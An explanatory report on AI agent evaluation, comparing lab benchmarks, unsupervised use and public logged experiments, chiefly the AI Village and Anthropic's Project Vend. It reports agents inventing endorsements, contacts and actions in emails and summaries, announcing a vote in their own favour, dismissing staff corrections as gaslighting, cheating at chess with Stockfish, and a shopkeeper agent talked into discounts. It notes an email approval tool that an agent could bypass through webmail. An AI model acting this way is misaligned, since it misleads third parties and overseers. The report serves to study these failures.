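# Public, Logged AI Agent Experiments Compared with Laboratory Tests and Unsupervised Use

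## What lies between laboratory tests and unsupervised use of AI agents

An AI agent is an AI model that takes actions over many steps using tools such as a web browser, an email account or a payment card. The companies that develop these models test them as agents before release, mostly on prepared tasks inside a closed computer system. After release, anyone with an account can run an agent on the open internet, and nobody has to record what it does there. A few organisations do something between these two. They run agents for weeks or months on real services, with real money and real people, record what the agents do, and publish an account of it. The best known of these structured public experiments are the AI Village, in which agents from several companies work in public view, and Project Vend, in which Anthropic had its model Claude run a small shop.

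People run public, logged experiments with AI agents in the hope of finding the kinds of surprises that outsiders discover by tinkering freely, while someone is watching and can later determine which agent did what. It is still unclear whether the experiments achieve either goal.

### How a model becomes an agent

A language model on its own takes in text and produces text. To make an agent of it, somebody writes a program around it, the scaffold, which holds instructions, a memory and a list of tools. The scaffold sends the model the goal, the tool list and a history of what has happened so far. The model's reply is still only text, but some of that text names a tool and what to do with it: send this message to that address. The scaffold's code carries out the command, adds the result to the history and sends the whole lot back to the model. The loop runs until the model's output marks the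 task as finished, the budget runs out, or the operator stops it. (The operator is the person or organisation that sets up the agent, gives it its goal and can switch it off.)

Suppose someone asks a model to organise a retirement lunch for twelve colleagues. Without tools, the model produces a list of restaurants and a draft invitation, and if the draft has the wrong date, the person reading it fixes it. With an email account and a bank card, the same model books a table, pays the deposit and sends twelve invitations with the wrong date before anyone has checked them. The model is no more capable than before, but its mistake now affects the restaurant and the guests. They are third parties, meaning people an agent affects who never agreed to take part.

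Sending mail and spending money are affordances, things a scaffold makes it possible for a model to do. *The Loss of Control Playbook* (2025), a paper on how AI systems might slip out of human control, separates affordances from capabilities. A system's capabilities set a ceiling on what it can achieve, and its affordances partly determine how close it gets to that ceiling in a given setting. Permissions can narrow an affordance without removing it: a card with a $50 limit, say, or a mail account that can save drafts but not send them. Counting tools is a poor way to find out what an agent can do, because one tool often brings several actions with it. *With Great Capabilities Come Great Responsibilities* (2025), a framework for governing agents, gives the example of a single connector to the code-hosting site GitHub, through which an agent can read proposed changes and also commit code of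 its own. (The framework uses the words differently and files such actions under "capabilities".)

A laboratory result is therefore harder to interpret than it looks. METR (2024), which evaluates AI models, advised testers to give a model the best scaffolding and tools available, including at least a command line and a way to handle tasks too long for the model's memory. METR described this advice as informed guesswork and expected developers to have much better agents than the ones it supplied. The advice only makes sense if the score depends on the scaffold, so a test result applies to a model and its scaffold together. When an outsider writes a new scaffold, or connects a bank account that nobody at the developer thought of connecting, the old result doesn't cover the new combination.

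### Auto-GPT

In March 2023, about two weeks after OpenAI released its GPT-4 model, the game developer Toran Bruce Richards published Auto-GPT, a program he had built on OpenAI's public programming interface (ETCentric, *Auto-GPT Generates Social Sizzle, Ushers in Era of AI Agents*, 2023). A user typed in a goal, and the program had GPT-4 break it into tasks, put them in order, carry them out with plug-ins for browsing and other access, store notes in an outside memory, and add new tasks to the queue. Users could soon connect a bitcoin wallet as well. OpenAI had not tested GPT-4 inside Auto-GPT before releasing the model, because Auto-GPT had not yet been published.

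Auto-GPT did not work very well. In *On AutoGPT*, published that April, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz found almost nothing that it had accomplished, apart from some reports that it was useful for market research. It lost focus, got caught in loops and left tasks unfinished. Someone still set up ChaosGPT, a version instructed to cause mayhem and destroy humanity. Mowshowitz judged Auto-GPT harmless for the time being, but thought people would keep tinkering until something like it worked.

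### Why let outsiders experiment at all

A serious argument for welcoming Auto-GPT starts from what OpenAI calls iterative deployment, which means releasing AI systems in stages so that problems found at one stage can be corrected before the next. OpenAI's *How we think about safety and alignment* explains the reasoning. If AI progress came as one sudden jump, it would make sense to treat present systems with exaggerated caution as practice, and the company says this was its thinking when it first held back GPT-2. If progress is gradual, the current system is the best guide to the next one, and people have to use it before anyone can learn from it.

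Some evidence suggests that real use reveals problems that planning misses. OpenAI opened GPT-3 to outside developers from June 2020, and about two years later it reported that misuse often took different forms from those it had feared most. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes limited internal use of a model trained to work alone for long periods. The company saw failures that its existing tests had not caught. It paused access, wrote new tests based on the failures, added a monitor that reviews a whole run of actions and can halt a session, and then restored limited access. OpenAI concludes that no fixed set of tests can anticipate every behaviour. This is a company's account of its own model. It supports the claim that real use reveals failures that tests miss, but because the users were insiders, it does not show that outsiders find more than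 employees would.

That step of the argument relies on outsiders being numerous and odd. A developer's testers work from a list of risks they already worry about. Kapoor, Kirgis and colleagues (2026), in *Open-World Evaluations for Measuring Frontier AI Capabilities*, write that independent evaluations frequently turn up findings that internal red teams (staff who attack a system to find its faults) miss for this reason. They give no count, so "frequently" is their judgement. Mowshowitz made a cruder version of the point with ChaosGPT, arguing that however foolish an instruction is, somebody will deliberately give it to an agent almost at once.

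He also argued that if everyone refrained from building agents until models were very capable, the first agents anyone met would be powerful ones, a danger he called an agent overhang. Since people will not refrain, he preferred that they build weak agents now, so that failures serve as "fire alarms" while there is still time to correct the errors.

I find the weak joint here to be the assumption of gradual progress, which the whole argument needs.

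OpenAI concedes that lessons from earlier models are useful but not definitive for later ones. Observing a 2023 agent that often got stuck in loops reveals little about one that can follow a plan for a week. The argument also applies only to experiments that somebody would have run anyway. Testing an agent like ChaosGPT under controlled conditions shortly before a stranger runs one without them is clearly useful, but the benefit of building a much better one that no stranger would have attempted is doubtful. It is often hard to know beforehand which of these an experiment will be.

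Even if the argument holds, an experiment gives warning only if someone notices the behaviour, can trace it to the agent, model, scaffold and operator behind it, and can correct the cause. OpenAI could trace and correct the behaviour of its long-running model because it was the developer, operator and observer. Auto-GPT's users mostly failed at the first step. Mowshowitz remarked on how few of them posted any results, and supposed that most were more interested in using the tool than in reporting on it. If one of those runs did something worth knowing about, probably nobody but the user learned of it.

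The warning also has to come while mistakes do little harm. Auto-GPT's mistakes did little harm because it could barely finish a task, but that protection fades as models improve. OpenAI expects that the failures its tests miss may have greater consequences as models take on longer and more complex work.

### The two ends

An agent's mistakes are easy to notice and trace in a laboratory test. These tests are usually benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with automatic scoring. In SWE-bench, for instance, an agent tries to fix bugs from real software projects, and tests check its fixes. The agent works in a sandbox, a sealed-off computer environment, so its mistakes there hurt nobody. Evaluators know which model and scaffold they are running, and they can repeat the test later with a different model and compare the results.

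Laboratory tests lack breadth, and Kapoor and colleagues argue that their scores can be too high or too low. A task precise enough to score automatically is also precise enough to train on, so a high score may partly reflect training on similar tasks. A low score may mean only that the agent ran into a CAPTCHA or a limit on how often it could query a website. Cost narrows the tests further. One experiment in which Claude agents wrote a C compiler cost about $20,000, which is too expensive to repeat hundreds of times to get an average. A model may also detect that it is being tested and behave differently.

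Unsupervised use has the variety and realism that laboratory tests lack. Users bring different goals, different accounts and perhaps home-made scaffolds, and the agent deals with real shops, real inboxes and people who may be in a bad mood. But nobody records the run for study or answers publicly for it. The software may keep a log of the agent's actions and messages, but the log stays with the user, who has no duty to read it or share it. Most private use probably goes unexamined, though this is a guess based on how people set up such agents, not on a measurement.

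### Five dimensions for sorting evaluations

Kapoor and colleagues describe a gradient that runs from single questions and answers, through open-ended chat and agent benchmarks, to "open-world evaluations", which test an agent on one or a few long real-world tasks. Researchers judge these tests mainly by reading the agent's logs closely. Some agent benchmarks also include log analysis, so the border between the two is blurry. Kapoor and colleagues use five dimensions to place an evaluation on the gradient. The table below compares a benchmark, the AI Village and a private agent on these dimensions. They do not classify a private agent, so this report applies their definitions to fill in that column.

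| Dimension | A coding benchmark | The AI Village | A private agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Openness: live users and services, or a sandbox? | Sandbox | Live services and people | Usually live services and people |
| Complexity and duration: days or weeks of human effort, or minutes or hours? | Mostly minutes or hours per task | Goals that take weeks, in a project lasting months | Anything from one errand to months of work |
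| Number of tasks: a few, or a large suite? | Large suite | A few open-ended goals | Whatever the owner wants done |
| Human intervention: may people help the agent past incidental obstacles? | No, beyond setting up | Set-up only | Yes, whenever the owner likes |
| Method of evaluation: close reading of logs, or one overall score? | Share of tasks passed | Mainly close reading of logs | None; the owner sees whether the job got done |

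No single row determines whether an evaluation counts as open-world. Kapoor and colleagues count the AI Village as one, although their survey lists its human role as set-up only. They also count a run in which Claude played a Pokémon game in a sandbox, because it was one long task and people judged the results by watching how it went.

A private agent can match an open-world evaluation on the first four rows of the table, and on intervention it can fit the description better than the AI Village does. It fails on the bottom row because Kapoor and colleagues count a deployment as an evaluation only when someone systematically and publicly documents the agent's part in it. For example, when Anthropic used agents to find security holes in the Firefox browser, the main aim was to get the holes fixed, so the project qualifies only to the extent that such documentation exists.

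### Five questions for every case

These dimensions sort evaluations by what people can learn from them about an agent's abilities. They leave out who could have stopped the agent and who bore the consequences when it went wrong, and an early warning is of little use if nobody can stop the agent. Five further questions cover these points, and they apply equally to a company's demonstration and to an agent on someone's home computer.

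1. Who chose the goal and the scaffold? If the model's developer chose both, the experiment may stay close to what the developer already had in mind, which weakens the case for it as a stand-in for outsiders.
2. What could the agent do? The answer should cover permissions as well as tools. An agent that can propose a purchase and an agent that can make one may run on identical software.
3. What did the operator record, and who can read it? Some operators publish full logs and some publish only their own summary, in which case readers depend on the operator's choice of what to tell. Full logs are no guarantee either. They can run to hundreds of millions of tokens (the word fragments that models process), and Kapoor and colleagues warn that no single pass through them is sure to catch everything.
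4. Who could intervene, and how fast? Someone who checks on an agent every evening can stop tomorrow's emails but cannot recall this morning's.
5. Who bore the cost of errors? On a benchmark, nobody does. With the retirement lunch it was the restaurant and twelve guests, none of whom had heard of the experiment.

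## The AI Village: agents from several companies working in public view

On 2 April 2025, the non-profit Sage gave four AI agents a computer each, put them in a group chat and told them to choose a charity and raise as much money for it as they could. The project, the AI Village, has run every weekday since, usually with a new goal every week or two. Anyone can watch the agents live, replay past days and read the chat, the agents' memories and the reasoning they produce before they act. Together these records are close to a full public log, which one outsider has used to reconstruct an incident a day after it happened.

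Sage chooses the goals and writes the scaffold. The companies whose models it runs (OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, xAI, DeepSeek and Moonshot AI so far) do neither, so at least the goals aren't chosen by a developer to test its own concerns.

### How the loop runs

*How the AI Village works* (2026), by Sage's director, Adam Binksmith, describes the usual agent loop, which runs mostly through a screen and a mouse. The Village's server starts each prompt with a text by Sage's staff about the agent's situation and tools. It then adds the memory the agent has written for itself, followed by the latest messages from the other agents and the agent's own recent actions and accompanying reasoning. The model picks one action, such as a click at certain coordinates or a post to the chat, and the next prompt includes a screenshot of the result.

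A model can take in only a limited amount of text at once, so after every 40 actions the scaffold prompts the agent to note down what it wants to keep. The server adds the note to the end of the memory and starts a new session. The agent has to rewrite its notes in a shorter form only once the whole memory passes a certain length. Between sessions, the agent keeps only this memory, any files it has saved, and a tool for searching old chat. Binksmith mentions agents that stop noting that they have a Twitter account and never tweet again.

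Repeated summarising can distort an agent's notes, which is a worse problem than forgetting. Christine Kozobarich points out in *What To Expect When You're Expecting (A World of Multi-Agent Systems)* (2026) that it tends to keep a conclusion and lose the doubt that came with it, so a note that a claim is probably true becomes, two rewrites later, a note that it is true. Kozobarich followed the Village as an outside observer for the magazine *Asterisk*, though she has also written a guest post for the Village's own blog.

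Each agent can install any program on its Linux machine and has a Google account with Gmail, a GitHub account and the means to put a website online. Staff post the goal in the chat, repeat it in the agents' standing instructions, and then mostly leave the agents alone. Binksmith says staff send one to four steering messages in a 20-hour week, in addition to pausing for repairs. Kapoor and colleagues describe the human role as "set-up only", which slightly understates this involvement.

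In the early months, any viewer could also post in the chat. Viewers got stuck agents moving again, sent them on errands and sometimes trolled them. Sage's accounts differ on when this stopped. Binksmith gives August 2025, while Shoshannah Tekofsky, in *What did we learn from the AI Village in 2025?* (2026), puts it midway through a shop-keeping contest. According to the timeline on AI Digest, the website where Sage runs the Village, that contest began on 26 June and was over by mid-July. The date affects how much of the 2025 record counts as the agents' own work.

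### From four agents to 27

| When | Agents | Hours per weekday | Who gives the figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| April to June 2025 | 4 | 2 | Tekofsky |
| July to September 2025 | 7 | 3 | Tekofsky |
| October to December 2025 | 10 | 4 to 5 | Tekofsky |
| February 2026 | 11 | 4 | Tekofsky |
| June 2026 | Over 15 | 4 | Binksmith |
| 2026, probably after June | 27 | 8 | Kozobarich |

The last row gives the latest recorded size. It probably dates from after June, because in June Binksmith still described an eight-hour day as something Sage would like to reach. The project's blog, AI Village, was still publishing findings in July 2026.

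The AI Village is cheap by the standards of AI research. Binksmith puts the cost of computing and infrastructure at around $10,000 a month as of June 2026. A donor who gave $100,000 argued in *My pitch for the AI Village* that the field should spend something like $4 million a year on it, but called that figure a wild guess.

Reading the output is harder to pay for. Four agents working two hours a day produce eight agent-hours of output, while 27 agents working eight hours a day produce 216. Binksmith admits that "there's a great deal we ourselves don't dig into or notice". Nearly every problem described below was in the public log for some time before anyone at Sage acted on it.

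### What the agents got done in 2025

Between April and December 2025, Sage set 16 goals and ran 19 models. Tekofsky lists the agents' successes. For the first goal, they raised about $2,000 for charity ($1,984 according to the timeline), split between Helen Keller International and the Malaria Consortium. They then wrote an interactive story and tried to get 100 people to celebrate it in person, and 23 came to Dolores Park in San Francisco.

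These two results are the best known and the least autonomous. Humans were in the chat throughout, and Tekofsky says in *Research Robots* (2025) that many of the agents' most effective actions in both seasons began with a human suggestion. Later results depended less on viewers. The agents sold about $200 of merchandise from shops they had set up, though viewers could still post in the chat for part of that contest. With the chat closed, one agent gained 98 subscribers for its newsletter in a week. But the audience and customers were often people who already followed the Village.

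Some of the agents' successes were odd. In a chess tournament, the only agents to deliver checkmate had quietly used Stockfish, a chess program, to choose their moves. Google's Gemini 3 Pro emptied an inbox by archiving every email.

Sage has also tried giving a Village goal to one agent working alone. Tekofsky says that a lone agent typically does about as well as the whole group, though this is based on only a few runs. Adding agents lets errors spread from one to another and, if this result holds, adds little to the output.

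### The contact list that did not exist

The worst such error came during the planning of the park event, when OpenAI's model o3 told the other agents about a nonexistent list of 93 contacts to invite. The others went along with it, and Tekofsky estimates that every agent spent more than eight hours searching for the list and working on plans based on it. The Village ran for two hours a day at the time, so this took up more than four days of the whole group's work.

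Tekofsky, in *What Do We Tell the Humans?* (2025), offers a likely explanation of how o3 produced such things. Sage gave o3 a fresh memory and asked it to open a Twitter account. When it got stuck, it proposed a made-up name and password as a placeholder. This is harmless while the placeholder is labeled as one in memory, but once a rewrite drops the label, the next session starts with what looks like a real account. Tekofsky compared o3 with the other agents and found that none of them shared the habit.

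Agents in a group can also catch each other's mistakes. When viewers voted on whether o3 should remain leader of the event, o3 announced a result in its own favour without checking the votes. Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet checked and found that nine of the thirteen votes were against o3. The agents seem to have been much worse at concluding from a failed search for a list that the list did not exist. Sage removed o3 after months of such behaviour.

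### Two fundraisers, a year apart

In spring 2026 Sage set the charity goal again with newer models and a similar number of running hours. The agents raised $510, about a quarter of the 2025 total. Treating these totals as benchmark scores would imply that AI models had become much worse at fundraising in a year.

Tekofsky (2026), in *More capable AI, less money raised*, rightly rejects that reading, because far more than the models had changed. In 2025 most of the donations came from viewers, who could chat with the agents while they watched. In 2026 the chat was closed, fewer people followed along, and an AI agent asking for money was no longer much of a novelty. The agents had also just spent a week on social networks built for AI agents, and they kept promoting the fundraiser there, to other agents who had no money to give. One such site had 37 writers and 187,460 comments, all but 190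 of them written by Claude Opus.

Sage had also changed the rules. Kozobarich, writing about a recent Doctors Without Borders fundraiser, probably the same one, mentions that the agents were told not to contact strangers. The 2025 agents had no such rule. Sage introduced the restriction to protect the public, but it also lowered the score on any goal that depends on reaching people, by an unknown amount.

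Comparisons within a single goal are more reliable. In one chess tournament, Claude Opus 4.5 played 15 matches and the much older Claude 3.7 Sonnet played 8. In a museum-building goal, Opus 4.5 made 18 exhibits and 3.7 Sonnet made 8. In each case, both agents had the same task, rules and week. But there was only one copy of each agent, with one history, and the counts don't measure the quality of the matches or exhibits.

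### A study on human subjects

In September 2025 Sage told the agents to design, run and write up an experiment on people. The agents chose to study how far people trust recommendations from an AI. Claude Opus 4.1 planned 90 experimental conditions and 126 participants, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet drafted forms for in-person sessions, although the agents had no rooms to hold them in.

According to Tekofsky's *Research Robots*, the forms also offered participants money, confidentiality and ethics approval, none of which anyone could deliver. GPT-5 wrote a separate survey with false promises of payment and an ethics board, but never sent it to anyone.

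Staff intervened early this time. AI Digest's *Design, run and write up a human subjects experiment* includes a day-by-day summary written by Claude Sonnet 4.5, with a warning about inaccuracies. On the fourth day, a staff member named Zak told the agents to drop their ambitious design and run something they could carry out. On the ninth day, he pointed out that they were still promising confidentiality, although the Village publishes everything. The agents then removed the promise and added a notice that answers would be public.

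Thirty-nine people took part. When Opus 4.1 exported the data on the last day, it turned out that the study had no experimental condition. The survey asked for the last digit of each person's birth year to sort people into groups, but the agents had never built the sorting, so the survey could not have tested anything.

Staff corrected this one study in the chat, but no standing rule appears to have come out of it. Tekofsky says that along with the corrections, staff encouraged outreach by reminding the agents that they could recruit through Twitter, email and human helpers. Opus 4.1 wrote to more than 25 professors, according to the AI-written summary, and almost none responded. Claude 3.7 Sonnet ran a larger campaign, mostly to addresses it had made up.

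### Three hundred emails

On 20 October 2025 the agents' goal became reducing global poverty as much as possible. They built a web page that helps people work out which benefits they may be entitled to, and began promoting it to charities. From 3 November their goal was to create a popular daily puzzle game, and they wrote to games journalists and podcasters about it. Within two weeks four Claude models had tried to send about 300 emails. Most contained false claims, but most also went to invented addresses, so only a few dozen reached a person. The invented addresses limited how many people received false claims, but a more capable agent would have found the right addresses.

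Tekofsky traces one claim to a refusal from the charity Heifer International, which had separately turned down two of the agents, Opus 4.1 and Sonnet 4.5. Opus 4.1 correctly recorded the refusal it received. Sonnet 4.5 reasoned that because Heifer had declined politely, somebody there must have reviewed the tool. It told the other agents that Heifer had declined but had also "validated" the page, and that they could use this as "social proof".

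Over the following emails the claim grew:

- Sonnet 4.5 wrote that Heifer found the tool valuable, and later that a senior director there had tested it.
- It told another charity, GiveDirectly, that Heifer had tested how fast the page loaded. It was o3 that had done so.
- Claude Haiku 4.5 wrote that Heifer had adopted the tool, and added one or two more charities that were supposedly signing up.
- Opus 4.1, which had its own refusal on file, wrote that Heifer was "deploying globally".

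Kozobarich quotes an even later version, in which Heifer's teams were checking more than 100 million potential beneficiaries and had cut manual screening by 90 percent.

Opus 4.1's memory is the most useful evidence here. Sage found the refusal and the "social proof" claim side by side in the same memory file. The server includes that file in every prompt, so the refusal was in the prompt each time the model wrote the opposite, and forgetting can't explain the false claim. Tekofsky calls this doublethink and found no declared plan to mislead anyone.

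Sonnet 4.5's bad inference and the gossip that followed don't explain everything, because the puzzle-game emails also contained false claims and there was no rejection letter to misread. Apart from Sonnet 4.5, which claimed from the start to have followed one recipient's channel "for years", the Claude agents kept fairly close to the truth for their first five to ten emails. Later emails included made-up accounts of teachers using the game as a daily warm-up and healthcare organisations rolling it out nationwide, along with invented testimonials and user numbers. In one case, the model was filling in what a promotional email normally contains, and its only recorded reasoning was a note that growth figures would demonstrate relevance.

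GPT-5 sent seven emails that included invented endorsements. Gemini 2.5 Pro also sent seven, all truthful, and Tekofsky half-jokingly calls it the most honest agent so far. But most of the Claude agents also stayed close to the truth for their first five or ten game emails, so seven emails are too few to tell whether Gemini is more honest.

Tekofsky does not say which day staff noticed. She published the findings on 21 November, about a month after the poverty goal began, and mentions no correction to the people who received the emails. Staff did not approve messages before they went out.

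Her post now includes a note that Sage has told the agents not to send unsolicited email. Sage made this rule later, after a different set of recipients had complained, though a reader could take it as the response to the 300.

### Thank-you notes at Christmas

For the holidays, Sage told the agents to do random acts of kindness, and several decided to thank well-known programmers by email. It's FOSS's *Co-Creator of Go Language is Rightly Furious Over This Appreciation Email* quotes a Village summary describing "hundreds" of messages and complaints from the programmers Dan Abramov and Guido van Rossum. The "hundreds" figure may be unreliable, because the summaries on the Village's timeline are AI-written and the one for the poverty goal includes the false claim that no charity ever replied. Heifer replied twice.

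Rob Pike, co-creator of the Go programming language and of UTF-8, the web's standard text encoding, was the recipient who made the news. He posted the email publicly with a string of obscenities, wrote "I can't remember the last time I was this angry," and objected to what the AI industry was doing to the planet and to society.

In *How Rob Pike got spammed with an AI slop "act of kindness"*, the programmer Simon Willison (2025) couldn't easily find the incident in the Village's replay page, so he downloaded the data behind the page and searched that. He found that Claude Opus 4.5 had picked Pike for its third act of kindness of the day. It got his email address by adding ".patch" to the web address of a code change on GitHub, which reveals the author's email. It then filled in the message through Gmail, one field at a time, over several short sessions.

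The agent sent the email six minutes after its first log entry. In that time it recorded three times that the message had not gone out yet. All of this was public, but nobody stepped in. Full logging did not keep the email from reaching Pike, but it let an outsider explain the email by the next day. Most recipients of spam never get such an explanation.

Attribution worked less well in public than in the log. The email named and linked to the AI Village, and included a notice at the bottom that the sender was an AI system. But it was signed "Claude Opus 4.5", and Willison saw people angry at Anthropic, which had no part in running the experiment. Recipients could tell from the signature who had built the model, but they needed to know who had deployed it.

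Willison's main complaint was that agents were allowed to email strangers with no human review. He thought the November post about the 300 emails missed this point by dwelling on the agents' errors, since agents obviously make errors. He seems right. The email Pike received had no errors that anyone has pointed out, yet it made him angrier than any of the false emails are known to have made anyone.

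Binksmith answered that the agents had not emailed many people until recently and that Sage had not really dealt with the question. Sage then added a line against unsolicited email to the agents' instructions and told them the same in the chat. He granted that Sage "probably should have made this prompt change sooner", when the agents began writing to charities in the autumn, but still thought the emails had wasted little time. Tom Hawking, in *Legendary Dev Loses His Mind Over AI Agent's Unsolicited 'Act of Kindness'*, was unimpressed, especially by Binksmith's defence that watching how agents pursue open-ended goals is "generally valuable and important". That work may well be valuable, but Pike had not agreed to take part in it.

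### An instruction, then an approval tool

Willison at first thought an instruction was a weak remedy and would have switched off the email accounts. He changed his mind when he saw how much else the agents could do. An agent with a browser can register for free webmail, so it could still send email without the account it was given.

By June 2026, Sage had also begun requiring agents to submit the recipient and text through an approval tool before contacting a real person or posting on a website meant for people. Staff approve a message only if they expect it to be of substantial value to the recipient. Binksmith explains that the agents often overestimated that value or did not consider it at all. Agents don't need approval to reply to people who wrote first or to message AI agents outside the Village.

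This answers Willison's objection, because a human now reads the message before the agent sends it. But as Binksmith describes the tool, it works only if the agent uses it. If staff refuse, the scaffold returns an instruction not to send the message. Binksmith describes nothing that would stop the agent from opening a browser and sending it anyway.

Agents usually follow such instructions, but not always. Kozobarich describes an episode in which the agents invented a document and spent a day looking for it. When humans told them it did not exist, some of them treated the correction as gaslighting. They took the long search in their records as evidence that the document existed. One of the agents later wrote a Village history that presented the episode as the moment they chose to trust their shared experience over the authorities. In another case, the agents voted out a colleague during a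 game because of a technical failure. Staff confirmed the failure was real, but the agents let the vote stand. One of them noted in its memory that the colleague had falsely claimed technical problems.

Staff messages in the chat are summarised in the same way as all other text. The only thing Sage can do without the agents' cooperation is switch them off.

### The 64 cases

In November 2025 Tekofsky wrote that Sage had never caught an agent stating in its reasoning that it would lie and then doing so. The false claims in the emails prompted Sage to search 109,000 summaries of the agents' reasoning. It found 64 cases in which an agent stated an intent to fabricate information and then did it, for instance by reporting a made-up web address or an action it had never taken. Some of these cases had presumably already been recorded when Tekofsky wrote her post.

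Sixty-four in 109,000 is about one in 1,700. The figure is easy to quote as a rate of deception, and it isn't one.

The autumn emails alone show that the review's count leaves out many false claims. Most of the roughly 300 emails attempted over two weeks contained false claims, which makes more than 150 such emails, over twice the number of cases found in the whole review. Sage found no stated intent to fabricate in the Claude agents' reasoning behind those emails, so the review would not have counted them. Its search found only cases where a model's reasoning stated that intent beforehand, and these may be a small and unusual part of the total.

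The 109,000 is also a poor denominator. An agent that works through a mouse and a screen produces reasoning about scroll bars, menus and whether the last click worked, and very few of those steps give it a chance to deceive anybody. If the same agents had sent email through a direct connection, with one step per message, the denominator would have been smaller and the apparent rate much higher, with no change in the agents' honesty.

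The numerator also contains errors, which could make it too low or too high. A summary can omit the sentence that reveals an agent's intent, so that a case is missed. o3 had a habit of writing down "synthetic" data when it failed to find real data, which could be mistaken for a stated intent to fabricate, though it looks more like a placeholder that later lost its label. Tekofsky also doesn't break the 64 down by model or goal, so they might come from many agents or mostly from one.

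The evidence is still a useful existence proof. Models in ordinary deployment sometimes wrote that they would make something up and then did so, without anyone trying to trick them into it. Two months earlier, Sage had thought it had no example of this.

### What Sage concedes, and who else has looked

Sage openly acknowledges most of this. Tekofsky says the Village provides existence proofs rather than controlled measurements, and explains why.

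Sage runs only one copy of each model, with one memory, so nobody can tell whether a model's behavior comes from its character or its history. During the shop contest, Gemini 2.5 Pro kept missing the buttons it was trying to click and recorded each miss as a software bug. In the next session it read those notes, and the next miss looked like another bug. It then spent days describing itself as trapped and published a plea for help. A fresh copy might have done the same, or it might have listed its T-shirts and continued with the contest.

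The agents also interfere with each other's work, as with the contact list, so a strong model may look weaker in the Village than it would alone. The models of early 2025 in particular were weak at operating a computer by mouse and screenshot, and some of them would have done better with text commands.

The scaffold could also hold models back because it is built for general use rather than a specific task. Sage informally checked this by running a second copy of Claude Opus 4.5 for four months in a different scaffold based on Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool. Binksmith reports no major difference. This is somewhat reassuring about general-purpose scaffolds, though the check covered only one model and included no scores. A scaffold built for a particular job could still do much better at it.

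Tekofsky observed that by late 2025 the agents more often assumed that they were in training or a test. Gemini 3 Pro, for example, wrote of the date "in this simulation". This makes later results harder to interpret, because such an agent may send real emails without treating the recipients as real people.

Outsiders have checked parts of the record. Willison rebuilt one email from the logs, and his version matches Sage's. Kozobarich followed the agents over a long period and reached conclusions similar to Sage's about memory and group agreement. Like Sage, Kozobarich worked by reading and picking out episodes, and neither outside check included any counts.

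In June 2026 Sage opened the data to researchers on request, so false claims can now be counted. AI Village's dataset page describes a nearly complete export that includes every computer session with its screenshots, the chat, the memories and the goals. No independent re-analysis seems to have been published yet. The outgoing email would be an obvious place to start. A researcher could take every message the agents tried to send, count the false claims, and divide by the number of messages, separately for each model. That would give a rate of false claims in the Village's email, which can't be calculated from the 64 cases.

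## Project Vend: an AI shopkeeper in Anthropic's offices and a newsroom

About three weeks before Sage's agents began raising money for charity, Anthropic put an AI model in charge of a small shop in the lunchroom of its San Francisco office. The experiment, Project Vend, was still running in 2026. Unlike Sage, Anthropic had built and was selling the model it tested. It has published two posts of summaries and excerpts rather than logs. The rest of the record comes from its project partner, Andon Labs, and from journalists, some of whom were also customers.

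### A fridge, some baskets and an iPad

Customers took what they wanted from a small fridge with baskets stacked on top and paid on an iPad. The first phase ran from 13 March to 17 April 2025, according to Vedomosti's *Нейросеть за прилавком* (2026). *Project Vend* (2025), Anthropic's first post on the experiment, covers this phase and includes part of the agent's instructions.

The shopkeeper was Claude Sonnet 3.7, which Anthropic nicknamed Claudius. According to its instructions, it owned a vending machine, should make a profit by stocking popular products from wholesalers, and would be bankrupt if its balance went below zero. It could search the web, keep notes, change the prices on the iPad, send email and talk to customers over Slack, a workplace chat service. As in the Village, the notes served as its long-term memory.

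Claudius's instructions described the staff of Andon Labs, an AI safety company, as people who would restock the fridge for an hourly fee, but left out that they also acted as the wholesaler. Claudius chose the stock and set the prices, but its email tool could not reach the outside world, so Andon staff read the messages it wrote to suppliers. If it had invented an endorsement, as the Village's agents did that autumn, an Andon employee would have received it instead of a charity.

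Andon's founders, Axel Backlund and Lukas Petersson, told the podcast Latent Space that they built the first version in about three days. They took the code of Vending-Bench, their simulated vending business, and replaced the simulated sales with real ones. They expected Claudius to study which snacks sold and adjust the selection. Customers also placed orders over Slack, though the founders had not designed a way for them to order, and those requests led to most of what the project is known for.

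### How the shop lost money

Anthropic's employees tried to make Claudius misbehave as soon as they could talk to it. They asked for methamphetamine, broadswords and flails, according to *What Is Claude?*, a *New Yorker* article by Gideon Lewis-Kraus that is based partly on visits to the office. Claudius turned down the dangerous requests. It was good at finding unusual products, and quickly located two suppliers of a Dutch chocolate milk.

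Then an employee asked, as a joke, for a cube of tungsten, a metal about as dense as gold. Others wanted one too, and Claudius started a line of what it called "specialty metal items". It quoted prices without looking up what the cubes cost and sold them at a loss. Lewis-Kraus reports that the cubes cut the shop's net worth by 17 percent on one day in April. Over the month, the shop's net worth fell from $1,000 to just under $800, according to the newsletter article *AI Runs the Store*. If the shop was still worth about $1,000 before that day's sales, it lost around $170 on the cubes, most of the month's loss.

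Claudius also missed chances to make a profit. When a customer offered $100 for a six-pack of Irn-Bru, a Scottish soft drink that costs about $15 online, Claudius replied that it would keep the request in mind. It sold Coke Zero for $3 next to a staff fridge where the same drink was free, and didn't change the price when a customer pointed this out. During the month, it raised only one price because of high demand, increasing the price of a citrus fruit from $2.50 to $2.95.

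The discounts are more interesting for safety than these lapses in business sense, because customers set out to get them. Employees talked Claudius into issuing discount codes, and it then let many other people use them to lower prices it had already quoted. Some customers made up their own codes, and one got 100 percent off. Claudius also gave away items ranging from a bag of chips to a tungsten cube. When an employee asked why it offered a 25 percent staff discount when about 99 percent of its customers were staff, it agreed that this was an excellent point. It announced an end to discount codes but was offering them again within days.

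Customers paid through Venmo, a payment app, and for a time Claudius told them to send the money to an account it had made up. Anthropic doesn't say whether anyone did.

The company concluded that it "would not hire Claudius", though it thought most of the failures could be fixed. It speculated that training as a helpful assistant had made the model too willing to grant customers' requests. Petersson later gave the same explanation. He had wanted an entrepreneur that would stock an item once five people had asked for it, but got an assistant that ordered it as soon as one person asked.

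### The blue blazer

On 31 March Claudius mentioned a conversation with Sarah from Andon Labs about restocking, but nobody called Sarah worked there. When an Andon employee said so, Claudius threatened to find another restocking service.

Lewis-Kraus writes that customers had been complaining about orders that never arrived, and that Claudius had reported an Andon employee to the company's management for an unprofessional tone. Claudius said it had also phoned Andon's main office to complain. Backlund replied that it seemed to have hallucinated the call, since Andon didn't have a main office. Claudius then said it had gone there in person, to 742 Evergreen Terrace, the fictional address of the family in The Simpsons.

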